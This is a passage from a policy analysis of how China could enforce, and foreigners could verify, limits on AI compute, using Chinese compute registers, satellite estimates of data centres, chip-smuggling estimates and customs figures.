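Enforcement in China also tends to come in campaigns, in which agencies act hard on the leadership's current priority and then move on. Campaigns could support a cap on hardware reasonably well, because a cluster that exceeds the cap will usually still be there when the next campaign begins. They could do very little to support a cap on operations, because a forbidden training run may have finished long before then.

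Local officials' careers have long depended on growth and investment, so they have much to lose by reporting a rising AI company in their city. They might delay an inspection, help the company word its declaration or not ask where the chips in a second building came from. Companies also resist disclosure. The National Data Administration, created under the planning agency in 2023, has reportedly met resistance when trying to take stock of the data that companies hold. Chips are easier to count than data, but a company that thinks an inventory will lead to restrictions has the same motive to leave things out.

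Fragmentation slows routine work, but a direct order from Xi would overcome much of it, as the Ant case suggests. Fragmentation also complicates diplomacy, because the foreign and commerce ministries can negotiate with Washington but lack the authority to align the industrial, security and military bodies that would have to carry out a deal. An American negotiator would want to know that those bodies had agreed to it too.

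### Inspection teams from Beijing

The usual reply to doubts about local enforcement is that Beijing has overcome local resistance before. In 2013 the government began a five-year campaign against air pollution. Officials in Hebei and Shandong, two heavily industrial provinces, protected their factories by under-reporting emissions, disabling air monitors and delaying enforcement. From early 2016 Beijing sent its own inspection teams, which bypassed the provincial authorities and disciplined many officials, and enforcement became much harder to avoid.

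This is a strong precedent for detecting unauthorised breaches. Central teams could arrive at a data centre without telling the city government, open the racks and compare the chips with the company's purchase records. Data centres might be easier to inspect than factories in one respect, because a factory can cut its emissions on the morning of a visit, while moving several thousand installed servers takes time and leaves traces.

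The precedent also shows the danger of building enforcement late. More than two years of the air campaign had passed before the teams went out, and a company could complete many training runs in that time. Everyone could see the polluted air, and residents complained about it, but a hidden cluster has few neighbours who would notice or care. If the rule concerned what the chips had computed, the inspectors would also need skills that inspecting smokestacks does not require.

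And the teams answered to Beijing, which could tell them to stay away from any cluster that the leadership had approved.

### Which limits China could enforce now

China could almost certainly enforce a cap on legal imports of a named foreign chip, and seems to have done so with the H200. It could also order state-owned operators to cap their clusters, and require large private developers to declare their biggest planned purchases, since the industry ministry already asks for the quantity and purpose.

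Beijing could probably also enforce a high ceiling on cluster size, such as 100,000 H100e. Only a few companies could afford to exceed it, all of them depend on official goodwill, and Beijing could punish them severely. The government would have to write the rule down, count Chinese chips along with foreign ones, and decide how to treat chips that a Chinese company uses abroad. Existing ministries could begin this work.

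The same approach would do much to enforce a high cap on training. At the 40% utilisation assumed earlier, 10,000 H100s would take nearly eight years to reach 10^27 operations, and 100,000 would take more than nine months. Officials could therefore catch most attempts to exceed the cap by watching only the few largest operators, unless someone secretly combined many smaller sites.

The strict limits proposed by Scher and colleagues would extend enforcement to universities, start-ups and regional computing centres, because about 500 H100s could reach the proposed ceiling of 10^24 operations in two months. Their rule against keeping more than 16 H100e outside a monitored facility would cover even smaller holders. The 20,000 H200s that ByteDance and Tencent received could be split into 1,250 groups of 16, and China already holds many more chips whose owners no single agency is known to have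 listed.

To enforce limits that low, Beijing would need a register of existing chips, including those sold second-hand, and inspectors with authority across ministries. It would also need technical staff who can tell a large training run from ordinary use. A planned national platform for monitoring compute might supply some of the data they need. Military sites would require separate orders from Xi. China could probably build much of this system faster than the United States could, but a ban on buying the H200 is not evidence that the system already exists.

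## What the Chinese state records about its own compute

Chinese ministries have counted the country's computing centres for several years, so Beijing could build a register of chips from existing records. In 2026 the ministries began replacing forms with automatic data feeds. Their stated aim is to find idle chips and match them with customers, and the records are better suited to that than to a compute limit.

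### How the data reach Beijing

In January 2026 the industry ministry ordered automated monitoring of computing resources in all 31 provincial-level regions and at key compute companies by the end of the year. According to China Central Television (2026), the regions and companies would join in two batches and report through the ministry's China Computing Power Platform, with a mechanism for checking data quality. The broadcaster did not list the data fields or name the companies.

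*First 10 Provinces Connect to China's National Computing Power Platform* (Zhu, 2025) reported that only ten provinces had linked their platforms to the national one in August 2025, and that the aim was to connect all 31 by 2028. Xinhua reported that all 31 were connected by September 2026 and that the national platform held billions of monitoring records. He Baohong, chief engineer of a research academy under the ministry, said the country could now establish how much compute it has. But the number of connected platforms doesn't show what share of each province's chips send data to them. Xinhua gave no figure for the key companies.

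Officials also collect data through forms. In *关于开展2024年本市算力资源摸底工作的通知* (2025), Shanghai's industry commission (上海市经济和信息化委员会) passed on a ministry request to register every computing centre above 100 standard racks. A standard rack is 2.5 kilowatts, so the threshold is about 250 kilowatts. Each H100 needs about a kilowatt, so a site with 250 of them could stay off this register. At 40% utilisation, that site could reach Scher and colleagues' ceiling of 10^24 operations in just under four months.

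In spring 2025, China's planning agency, industry ministry and National Data Administration held a national census of compute. Shanghai's census order (2025) covered centres that were running, under construction or planned at the end of March. Operators had to report their number of chips, the share of domestic chips, total compute, racks, occupancy, investment and energy efficiency. They had less than a week to submit their answers, on stamped paper and a USB stick.

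The National Data Administration also runs an annual survey, which it set out in *全国数据资源统计调查制度* (2025). National laboratories report the compute they own and the compute they rent. State-owned groups, banks and larger technology companies report total compute in trillions of operations a second. The survey also covers companies in other industries that have their own computing centres, but their form has no field for compute.

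The newest official total is 2,185 EFLOPS of AI compute at the end of June 2026 (one EFLOPS is 1,000 PFLOPS), up 177% in a year, according to China Central Television. Those figures are consistent with the 788 EFLOPS that Zhu gave for June 2025. Neither report explains how officials combine the registrations, the census and the automatic feeds, or how they avoid counting a site twice. Some of the growth could reflect better counting, since most provinces joined the platform over roughly the same period.

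### What the 72% figure measures

The best-known coverage figure is for a national monitoring and dispatch platform, which had connected 1.37 million of China's 1.88 million PFLOPS, or about 72%, by the end of March 2026, according to CGTN (2026). *China steps up efforts to build integrated nationwide computing power network* (Wang and Wu, 2026) explains that this is a test platform at Pengcheng Laboratory in Shenzhen. The platform covers the ten main clusters in the eight national hubs and some compute elsewhere. The industry ministry has its own platform, so the 72% does not describe the system that the January notice set up.

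The other 28% is about 510,000 PFLOPS. An H100 performs about one PFLOPS at 16-bit precision, which these totals use, so on paper the 28% is enough for about 50 clusters of 10,000 H100e. But officials already know about this compute, because they included it in the 1.88 million. A cluster hidden from them would appear in neither number. The 72% therefore measures progress in connecting known sites, and it could reach 100% while large clusters remained secret.

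CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) describes a national "trial and verification platform" that monitored 1,129 facilities but could schedule only 110,000 PFLOPS at the end of 2025, about 7% of the national total of 1.59 million. This is probably the Pengcheng platform, because the names are similar and the National Data Administration was involved in both announcements, though neither account confirms it. If so, the figures are consistent, since one is the number of facilities, another is the compute the platform can monitor, and the 110,000 PFLOPS is the compute to which it can send work.

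The state can monitor compute much more easily than it can direct it. Monitoring only requires an operator to send regular data about its chips and how busy they are. To take jobs from a national scheduler, the operator also has to set chips aside, accept outside software and agree on prices and priorities, and the customer's code has to run on whatever chips are free. ByteDance could plausibly report on all its data centres while refusing to take scheduled jobs at nearly all of them.

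For enforcing a compute limit, the monitored share matters more than the schedulable share. A scheduler can reject a forbidden job submitted to it but has no obvious way to stop owners from running the same job on their own machines.

### Labels for public compute

A third system labels each pool of compute. The ministry's *算力互联互通行动计划* (2025), a plan for connecting public compute, calls for a standard code that records each resource's owner, industry, location, type and specification. The ministry wanted the leading companies' public compute connected by 2026 and almost all public compute by 2028. "Public" here seems to mean compute that a state body or private company offers to outside users.

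Under the construction plan for the network's nodes (2026), a supplier registers with a regional service centre, receives a unique label and files it with the national node, and can then sell through the network. The regional node collects data on the supplier's resources and business and passes the data up. Local communications regulators build the labelling and monitoring systems, while companies build most of the market side.

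This arrangement relies heavily on suppliers wanting customers. Shanghai's data bureau and communications regulator (2026) invited suppliers to join the city's two compute platforms. To join, companies had to apply and promise to report the type and scale of their resources. In return, they could get introductions to customers and perhaps subsidies. An AI developer has little reason to apply if it needs all its chips for its own models, and no reason to apply if its cluster is illegal.

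The plan could also make a limit harder to enforce. The ministry wants software that can train one model on 10,000 or even 100,000 chips of different makes. That would help Chinese developers use mixed stocks of chips, but it would also make it easier to carry out a forbidden training run on whatever hardware was available.

### What one city asks its computing centres

The clearest public description of an automatic data feed comes from Xiamen, a city in Fujian province. Its *厦门市算力调度服务平台统一接口文档* (2025) is a technical manual for computing centres that send data to the city's dispatch platform. The manual is evidence of what Chinese officials can collect, but other cities and the national platform may use different fields.

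Every day, each centre sends:

- **Hardware:** an ID, brand, model and rated speed for every AI card, with the server that holds it and the pool to which the server belongs.
- **Customers:** each customer's name, company code and industry, and the amount of compute it rents, split into domestic and Nvidia chips.
- **Activity:** 24 hourly readings for each customer, including how busy its processors, memory and network connections were.

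Centres also upload their contracts, with dates, prices and the intended use. The manual lists 13 codes for that use, including smart transport, smart healthcare and smart agriculture, but none for training an AI model.

Some of the fields are less informative than they look. The card IDs in the examples resemble database entries, and the manual does not call for the manufacturer's serial number, so an inspector holding a chip might be unable to find it in the records. If a card's rated speed is a range, the centre enters the maximum. Another field records the share of a centre's compute that is rented out, though it appears to measure how hard the chips are working. A centre that has rented out half its compute enters 50%, even if the customers have left every chip idle.

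The hourly readings could still be useful for enforcement. In one of the manual's examples, a customer rents 100 PFLOPS. Running nonstop at its rated speed, that hardware could perform at most 2.6 × 10^23 operations in a 30-day month, about a quarter of the 10^24 ceiling. If the records are accurate and the customer rents nothing elsewhere, officials can rule out a forbidden run that month without knowing anything about the customer's software. Company codes would help them add up what one customer rents in several cities, though a developer could avoid this by renting through front companies.

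For a customer renting 10,000 PFLOPS, the same calculation gives 2.6 × 10^25 operations. Officials would know where to look, but not whether the customer had trained one large model. National totals have the same weakness. 李 (2026) gives 1.407 billion card-hours for China's public AI computing services as of December 2025. If every card had been an H100 at 40% utilisation, that would be about 2 × 10^27 operations, or 2,000 runs at the proposed ceiling. The real figure is probably much lower because many of the cards are slower, and card-hours don't show which type of card was used.

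### How officials check the data

Most of the checking starts with the companies. Under Shanghai's census order, operators were responsible for their answers and generally could not change them once submitted, and errors were to be traced and people held to account. In the annual survey, officials compare each answer with the previous year's and query large changes. This should catch typing errors and careless exaggeration, but it would be much less likely to catch a company that had left out the same building every year.

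Xiamen's centres encrypt and sign each report, so the city can confirm that it came from a registered centre and that nobody altered it on the way. But the signature covers whatever numbers the centre's software sends. If an operator removes 1,000 cards from its list before signing, the report will still pass this check.

Energy inspections offer a more independent check. *关于组织开展2026年度工业节能监察工作的通知* (2026), from Shanghai's industry commission, covers computing facilities above 800 standard racks, or about two megawatts, which is enough for around 2,000 H100s. If a site drew full power while its operator reported idle chips, inspectors would have good reason to ask questions. But the inspections concern energy efficiency, and under the industry ministry's 2024 inspection handbook, companies check themselves before officials review the results.

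A limit would also give companies and cities a reason to understate their compute. At present they usually benefit from reporting a large number. Hohhot, in Inner Mongolia, advertises more than 125,000 PFLOPS and wants to become the world's "compute valley" (廉, 2026). Local officials therefore have a reason to overstate what they have. Under a limit, checks designed to catch overstated figures might miss understated ones.

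Even old exaggerations could help conceal new chips. If a city had declared 5,000 chips that did not exist, it could later install 5,000 real ones without changing its declared total.

### The records compared with what a limit needs

The table compares the known records with the information an inspector would want. "Missing" means absent from the forms and rules described above, though a ministry may hold more than it has published.

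| What a limit needs | What the records contain | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Chip model and speed | Xiamen collects both for every card; the national census asked for chip numbers and the domestic share | Present in Xiamen, unknown in the national feed |
| Identity of each chip | Xiamen has a card ID but no serial number | Partial |
| Owner, location and user | Labels cover owner and location; Xiamen adds the customer | Present for public compute |
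| Links between chips | Xiamen records servers and pools but not how the network joins them | Missing |
| Operations in each run | Xiamen has hourly activity for each customer but nothing for each job | Missing, though officials can calculate an upper bound |
| Where a chip came from and where it went | Xiamen has no field for the seller, purchase date or disposal | Missing |
| Companies' private clusters | The January notice covers key companies, but their names and fields are not public | Unknown |
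| Sites of 100 racks or fewer | They fall below the registration line; some may appear in other records | Mostly missing |
| Military sites | Secret defence companies use their public names in the annual survey; coverage of the armed forces' own clusters is unclear | Unknown |
| Undeclared sites | Nothing, unless another record exposes them | Missing |

The records come closest to supporting a cap on cluster size. Officials could add up the cards in each pool and visit the largest pools, but they would have to check for themselves whether fast links joined two pools into one cluster. A cap on training operations would require a new kind of record, such as a log of each large job, and a way to stop operators from falsifying it.

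Private clusters are probably the most important unknown. Xiamen's manual sets every pool's type to "public", and the labelling plan also concerns public compute. China's largest training runs may well take place on chips that companies keep for themselves. If the "key compute companies" in the January notice include Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek, and if they report their internal clusters, Beijing will soon have most of what it needs to enforce a high cap. If the term mainly means telecom operators and companies that rent out compute, the largest gap in the register could be the biggest developers' own clusters.

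### What foreigners can see

Foreign governments can read the national totals, some city totals, many of the rules and the names of some sites. For example, Shanghai's public list of companies due for energy inspections in 2026, *上海市2026年度重点行业领域节能监察单位名单*, includes individual data centres, one of which is a Tencent centre for AI computing. The list could help a foreign analyst decide where to point a satellite, but it has no information about chips.

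Chinese rules restrict how site-level data can be shared and used. Shanghai's census order forbids companies to give or sell census data to any organisation or individual. For the annual survey, China's Statistics Law bars anyone from releasing information that could identify a respondent, or using it for anything except statistics. Even Chinese officials could not lawfully use a company's survey answers to punish it for breaking a limit.

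None of these rules gives anyone outside the Chinese state, including foreign governments, a right to inspect the entries or audit the totals. Foreigners can read Xiamen's blank form but not the answers. They can compare the national total with their own estimates of chip sales and production, but a rough match would not show where the chips are, and a mismatch could have innocent causes.

Agreement between the official figures is weak evidence too. The industry ministry and the National Data Administration publish fairly consistent totals, rising from 1.59 million PFLOPS in December 2025 to 1.88 million in March and 2.185 million in June. But the two bodies ran the 2025 census together and probably draw on many of the same company reports, so their figures could easily have the same omissions.

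### How a complete register could help or mislead

If Beijing shared a complete register, inspectors would not have to find the sites themselves. They could choose sites at random and compare the chips in each building with the entries. Suppose the register listed 1,129 sites, the number the test platform monitored in 2025, and 5% of the entries were false. Inspectors who visited 60 random sites would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one false entry, provided they could recognise it on site.

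Inspectors who visit randomly chosen sites from the register can check those entries, but they cannot find sites that Beijing left off. They would also have to start with suspicious buildings or batches of imported chips and check whether they appear in the register.

A good register could also help the state lie consistently. Suppose Beijing wanted to hide a site whose 20,000 chips were already in its records. If the records were scattered, officials might delete the site from the declaration but forget to change a provincial total, a customer's contract or a month of utilisation data. A central database would let them find all the related entries, remove them and recalculate the totals. They could then run their own quality checks to see whether the false version was consistent.

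Falsifying these records would still be risky because operators, cities and provinces may keep copies, grid companies have separate electricity records, and Beijing has already published some of the totals. Later changes to old entries would be much easier to detect if a foreign government had received a copy of the records, or a cryptographic fingerprint of them, before the deception began.

Keeping a secret site out of the register from the start would be simpler than deleting its records later. If a military cluster never reported to a city platform, inspectors could find every entry there accurate and still miss the cluster.

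## What outsiders can see without China's help

A cluster that Beijing leaves off its register still needs a building, electricity and cooling, which foreigners can look for without China's permission. They can also track chip sales, read company accounts and compare customs figures. This unilateral monitoring is fairly good at finding large data centres but much worse at finding small ones. Analysts have also used it to estimate China's total compute, but their best estimate could be wrong by a factor of almost two.

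### How Epoch AI sized up a Huawei data centre

Huawei owns the chips in Horinger, a large data centre in Hohhot, Inner Mongolia. *Huawei Horinger*, an entry the research group Epoch AI updated in November 2026, puts the site at 81,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) and 170 megawatts of IT power, the electricity used by the computing equipment.

The analysts first worked out which buildings probably held AI chips. Satellite images show builders clearing land in three zones in October 2023. Only two of the zones later had enough cooling equipment for AI work.

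Epoch AI then looked for signs that each building was running. A satellite records different colours at slightly different moments, so a spinning fan leaves coloured traces in the image. In March 2026, Building 4 already had cooling towers, but they had no water vapour above them and a crane still stood over the roof, so Epoch AI did not count the building as fully operational. By May the fans were turning and cars were parked in front.

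The cooling equipment also gives an estimate of power, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a model, built from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, that predicts how much heat a unit can remove from its type, its size and its fans. The analysts count the units and calculate:

IT power = capacity of each unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

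The overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting.

The last step is to estimate the number of chips from the power. Epoch AI infers that the site uses Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C processors, based on what Huawei had available when each building opened. It divides the IT power by the power one chip needs, including its share of the server and network, to get the number of chips. It then divides their combined speed by the speed of one H100 to get the total in H100e. Epoch AI also multiplies the buildings' capacity by about 76%, the reported share of racks in use across the surrounding Horinger New Area.

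| Building | Main evidence | In operation | H100e added | IT power added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finished structure, fans turning | June 2025 | 19,000 | 42 MW |
| 4 | Finished structure, fans turning, parked cars | May 2026 | 22,000 | 45 MW |
| 5 | Finished structure, fans turning | August 2026 | 40,000 | 83 MW |
| 2 | Local government notice of completion, plus three months to install servers | December 2026 (forecast) | 23,000 | 46 MW |
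| 6 | Construction visible, reported capacity of 100,000 chips | February 2028 (forecast) | 37,000 | 135 MW |

The first three rows add up to the current estimate. One report suggests the campus could eventually have 50 buildings, but Epoch AI treats that second phase as unconfirmed.

### Where the Horinger estimate could be wrong

Epoch AI thinks its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. For Horinger, that gives a range of about 120 to 240 megawatts. Assuming the same chips, the site would have the computing power of 58,000 to 113,000 H100s.

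Epoch AI's cooling-tower model has done well where analysts could check it. At a Google data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, they counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and calculated a capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly what a permit document implied. But misidentifying the equipment can make the estimate badly wrong. Epoch AI applied the model to what turned out to be air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin and got 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

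American permits often help correct such errors. Epoch AI lists no permits among its evidence for Horinger, so a similar mistake there might take longer to correct.

The occupancy figure is a weaker part of the estimate because it is an average for the whole area, and Huawei's buildings may be fuller or emptier than their neighbours. Satellite images can show that some fans are turning, but not how many servers are inside. The same calculation would give about 107,000 H100e if all the racks were in use and about 53,000 if half were.

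Several of the inputs also came from China. A local government announced that Building 2 was complete, and the occupancy rate and Building 6's planned capacity came from published reports. Officials and companies had reasons to publicise a successful project. They would have fewer if the site might break an international limit, and Epoch AI would then have to rely more on the images.

Even a perfect estimate of the hardware would not show what the chips were running. At 40% utilisation, 81,000 H100e could perform 10^24 operations, the training ceiling that Scher and colleagues propose, in less than nine hours.

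### How small a site satellites can find

Epoch AI knew roughly where to look for Horinger. Searching a whole country for an undeclared site is harder. The best public evidence on how well it works is a small test of a classifier, a program Joshua Clymer built in 2025 to tell data centres from other buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every sampled site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size.

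Those four sites drew between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the real detection limit could be well below 10. A method that finds half of all small sites would still miss all four about one time in sixteen.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that detection gets sharply worse below about 10,000 H100e, though they acknowledge that this figure depends on a single study and that intelligence agencies may do better. A limit around this size is physically plausible because large cooling towers, which look out of place on a small building, usually make economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts. Smaller data centres can use the same kind of cooling as hospitals and hotels. Koopmanschap and Barten also think that outsiders could not rule out a deliberately concealed site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, though hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

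False alarms are also a problem. If analysts scanned a million large buildings with a classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of the ordinary ones, they would have about 10,000 false leads to investigate, probably far more than the number of real data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, although it probably misses many in China. Analysts would need other evidence, such as company records or informants, to narrow the list.

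The conversion from 10 megawatts to 10,000 H100e assumes Nvidia hardware. Horinger needs about 2.1 kilowatts per H100e, roughly twice as much as Nvidia hardware, so 10 megawatts of similar Huawei equipment would provide only about 4,800 H100e. China's reliance on its own chips therefore makes a given amount of compute somewhat easier to see from above, though this advantage will shrink as Chinese chips become more efficient.

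Other physical methods usually need China's cooperation. Aircraft need access to Chinese airspace, and inspectors need utility records to study electricity use. Satellites are the main exception, so their limit matters greatly for unilateral monitoring.

Whether the limit is good enough depends on the rule being checked. A site with 10,000 H100e running all year at 40% utilisation could perform about 1.3 × 10^26 operations. That is 130 times the ceiling proposed by Scher and colleagues, but only about an eighth of the 10^27 ceiling in the most permissive proposals. Satellites could therefore provide useful evidence about a cap on clusters of 100,000 H100e or a ban on single-site training runs above 10^27 operations, but almost none about a rule against keeping more than 16 H100e outside a monitored facility.

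Public monitoring also has large gaps above the detection limit. Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity in early December 2026, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. Most of the sites in the database are American. A government with its own satellites could look at more places, but it would still have to choose which buildings to examine.

### Counting chips instead of buildings

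Outsiders can also estimate how many chips China has obtained and then ask whether the known data centres could hold them. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a 2026 estimate from a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, puts the total available to Chinese users at 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million.

| Source of compute | Central estimate (H100e) | 90% range | Main evidence |
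|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | Sellers' financial filings |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | Criminal cases, press reports and a simulation |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | Company reports and chip specifications |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | Tenders, reported projects and a simulation |

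The first three rows give about 1.8 million H100e inside China. The fourth concerns chips in other countries that Chinese companies use over the internet.

A second ChinaTalk analyst instead estimated how much compute Chinese companies would need to train and run their models, and also arrived at roughly 2.8 million. The two analysts compared notes only after finishing. Their agreement is encouraging, but both methods rely on uncertain assumptions, and the close match could be partly luck. ChinaTalk is confident of its figure only to within a factor of ten, and would be shocked if it were much more accurate than that.

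Legal purchases are the easiest to estimate, because Nvidia and AMD are public companies. Huawei accounts for about 700,000 of the 904,000 H100e in Chinese-made chips. ChinaTalk considers the domestic count more reliable than the smuggled and rented figures, partly because several Chinese chipmakers publish sales or plan to list on a stock exchange. But Beijing could tell its chipmakers to stop making these disclosures, and a secret government project could plausibly rely on domestic chips.

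The count also measures chips sold or acquired, so it includes chips that have burned out or have not yet been installed. Installed chips would matter more for a limit on training or cluster size.

### How many chips were smuggled

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents into China by the end of 2025, in breach of US export controls. The median estimate is 660,000.

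Epoch AI estimated the same flow in two ways. The first was to add up the chips allegedly smuggled according to indictments and investigative journalism, which came to nearly 300,000 H100e. Epoch AI lowered this total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then raised it to account for unreported smuggling. The second was to multiply the number of dealers selling restricted chips in China by the number of chips each might sell in a year, and add an allowance for buyers who did not use dealers.

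The first method gave a median of about 530,000 H100e and the second about 700,000. Combining the simulations produced the published range.

The most important unknown is the share of smuggling that investigators detect. Epoch AI considers rates from 10% to 80%. At 10%, the true total is ten times what investigators have found, but at 80% it is only a quarter more.

Even detected cases can be uncertain, as the dispute over Megaspeed shows. This Singapore company, which has rented Nvidia chips to Chinese customers, accounts for about 111,000 of the roughly 282,000 H100e in Epoch AI's table of alleged diversions. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025 at the US government's request and found about 86,000 of them.

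Nvidia later said that it had identified substantially all the chips after visiting more warehouses, but did not say how many it found there. Two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed denies smuggling. If Nvidia's revised account is right, the alleged total would fall by almost two-fifths. Epoch AI's median would fall by less, because its model already allowed for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's chips had gone to China.

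Outsiders can check smuggling allegations against a country's data-centre capacity. Grunewald describes a Bangkok company that reportedly received at least $2.5 billion worth of servers in an alleged smuggling scheme. The servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, when all of Thailand had only a few hundred. This makes it hard to believe that they all stayed in Thailand, though it doesn't show where they went.

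### What Chinese customs figures revealed

Some of the best evidence on the trade comes from China's own customs service. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis from the chip-research company SemiAnalysis, compares Chinese figures with those of the exporting countries. China records the country where a product was made, while Taiwan records the country it ships the product to. If a server made in Taiwan travels to China through Malaysia, Taiwan records an export to Malaysia, and China records an import of Taiwanese goods.

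China's figure for servers from Taiwan is 75 times as large as Taiwan's figure for servers sent to China. Anyone looking only at Taiwan's figure would miss almost all of the trade.

The gap does not measure smuggling directly, because trade statistics often don't match and the customs category includes ordinary servers that China can buy freely. Nanos and colleagues think many of the machines were AI servers, since those associated with Malaysia and Indonesia averaged about $350,000 to $450,000 each. That is a good argument, but average values can't show which chips were in a particular shipment. They also call the public figures infallible, which is too strong.

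Based on their wider data, they also say that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. At one kilowatt per H100, that would be around 1.5 million H100e, close to the top of Epoch AI's range. The two figures may be compatible, since Epoch AI's estimate stops at the end of 2025 and the average value of the servers rose sharply in 2026.

China's customs officers had little reason to hide these imports, which may have broken only American law. If China had accepted a limit on compute, a shipment over the limit would embarrass Beijing as well, and it could stop publishing the detailed figures. Foreign governments would still have the exporters' records, but they could not make the comparison with China's figures that exposed the indirect trade. Neither side's records would include chips that China made for itself.

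### Comparing the official total with the outside count

China reported 1.59 million PFLOPS of AI compute at the end of 2025, a total that officials assemble largely from operators' reports. An H100 performs 0.989 PFLOPS at 16-bit precision, so:

1,590,000 ÷ 0.989 ≈ 1.6 million H100e

ChinaTalk's count of chips inside China is about 1.8 million, 13% more than the other figure. The two are surprisingly close given how differently they were produced.

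The Chinese total refers to 16-bit calculations, while ChinaTalk compares chips by their speed at 8-bit precision. An H100's speed doubles from 0.989 PFLOPS at 16-bit to 1.979 PFLOPS at 8-bit, so any chip whose speed also doubles gets the same H100e score at either precision.

Other chips may have a different ratio. A hypothetical chip that performs 0.5 PFLOPS in both formats would count as 0.51 H100e at 16-bit precision but 0.25 H100e at 8-bit. If China had many such chips, ChinaTalk's method would give a lower total than the official method for the same hardware. Mistakes in the official data could have the opposite effect, for example if some operators reported their chips' 8-bit speed instead of the required 16-bit figure. Converting both totals properly would require a list of chip models, which Beijing has not published.

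The rough agreement between the two numbers is weak evidence for either, mainly because the outside estimate is so wide. The low ends of ChinaTalk's first three ranges add up to about 1.1 million H100e, and the high ends to about 3.0 million. This somewhat exaggerates the uncertainty, since all three estimates are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction. Even so, an official figure equivalent to 1.3 million or 2.5 million H100e would also have looked plausible.

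The two central estimates differ by about 200,000 H100e. That gap could be two secret clusters of 100,000 each, or it could come from chips in warehouses, differences in format and ordinary error. As many as 1.4 million H100e could be missing from the official total if the high end of the outside range is right, while the official total would be too high if the low end is right.

Using Epoch AI's median smuggling estimate instead of ChinaTalk's would raise the count inside China to about 2.0 million H100e, and using Epoch AI's upper estimate would raise it to almost 3.0 million. The official total may already include smuggled chips, since their owners have not necessarily broken Chinese law, but nobody outside the Chinese government can tell how many it includes.

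The two totals may also share errors. Chinese chipmakers' reports provide much of the evidence for domestic chips, and Chinese data-centre operators provide much of the official data. An exaggerated chip specification could raise both totals. Errors within the official total could also cancel out, if it omitted private clusters but included computing centres whose capacity local officials had overstated.

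The comparison is better at catching large omissions than small ones. If Beijing had declared 500,000 H100 equivalents, foreign analysts could have shown that legal purchases and domestic production alone probably exceeded that figure. They could not have made the same case if the declaration had left out only 100,000.

Outsiders can also test the reported growth against chip imports. The official total reached 2.185 million PFLOPS in June 2026, or about 2.2 million H100e, so China apparently added 600,000 H100e in six months. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s entered the mainland under the new licences between December 2025 and early November 2026. An H200 computes about as fast as an H100, so those chips can explain only a small part of the increase.

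Most of the growth must have come from Chinese chips, smuggling or better counting of existing sites. To supply all of that growth, Chinese factories would have needed to more than double their average pace since early 2024, which is possible in a growing industry but far from certain. Estimates of Chinese chip production in 2026 would help distinguish between these explanations, but would not show which data centres held the chips.

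### Whether concentration helps observers

Beijing's influence over where companies build makes some of this work easier. More than 80% of China's known compute sits in eight national hubs. Foreign analysts can photograph those regions often, follow the construction of large campuses and learn what a typical data centre there looks like. Local governments, including Hohhot's, have also advertised their projects.

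The remaining share is still large. A fifth of the official total at the end of 2025 would be about 320,000 H100e, enough for 32 clusters of 10,000 H100e each. The percentage, like the 72% monitoring figure, covers only known compute.

In the earlier model, concentration probably raises *a*, the chance of detecting an unauthorised breach, by more than it raises *b*, the chance of detecting a state-sanctioned one. A company that wants cheap power, fast approval and official support has good reasons to build in a hub, where many officials and competitors would be near any large undeclared cluster. The government, however, can exempt its own project from the policy and provide power wherever it chooses.

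If most commercial data centres are in the hubs, a large new facility elsewhere with heavy cooling deserves a closer look. It may have an innocent explanation, such as being a factory or a cryptocurrency mine, but analysts can investigate a short list of unusual sites more thoroughly than every large building in China.

### Chinese compute on foreign soil

Central control has the least effect on chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk's central estimate is that they rent the equivalent of about 1 million H100s, more than a third of the compute available to them. Much of this rented compute is in South-East Asia, including a large ByteDance project with the American company Oracle in Johor, Malaysia.

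The delay in sending data between countries seems unlikely to stop Chinese companies from using these chips for large training runs, although ChinaTalk cites it as a reason for doubt. The chips in a training run need fast connections to each other, but a run entirely inside a Malaysian data centre does not need a fast connection to Beijing. A compute limit that ignored rented chips would therefore leave out a large and useful part of China's supply.

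Beijing can order a Chinese company to stop renting chips abroad, but the foreign owner can rent the same chips to somebody else, and Chinese inspectors have no automatic right to enter a data center in Malaysia. Washington has more influence over the suppliers because it can make access to American chips depend on what their owners disclose. It can also ask the host country for help without involving China. Nvidia was able to audit Megaspeed because the chips were supposed to be outside China and their owner needed Nvidia's goodwill.

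Until November 2026, Washington used this influence only partly. In May, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) issued guidance telling exporters to seek licences before supplying advanced chips to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. But Chinese companies could generally still rent chips from non-Chinese owners. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a US agency was mapping these rentals by August, after a Chinese model called Kimi K3 drew attention to them.

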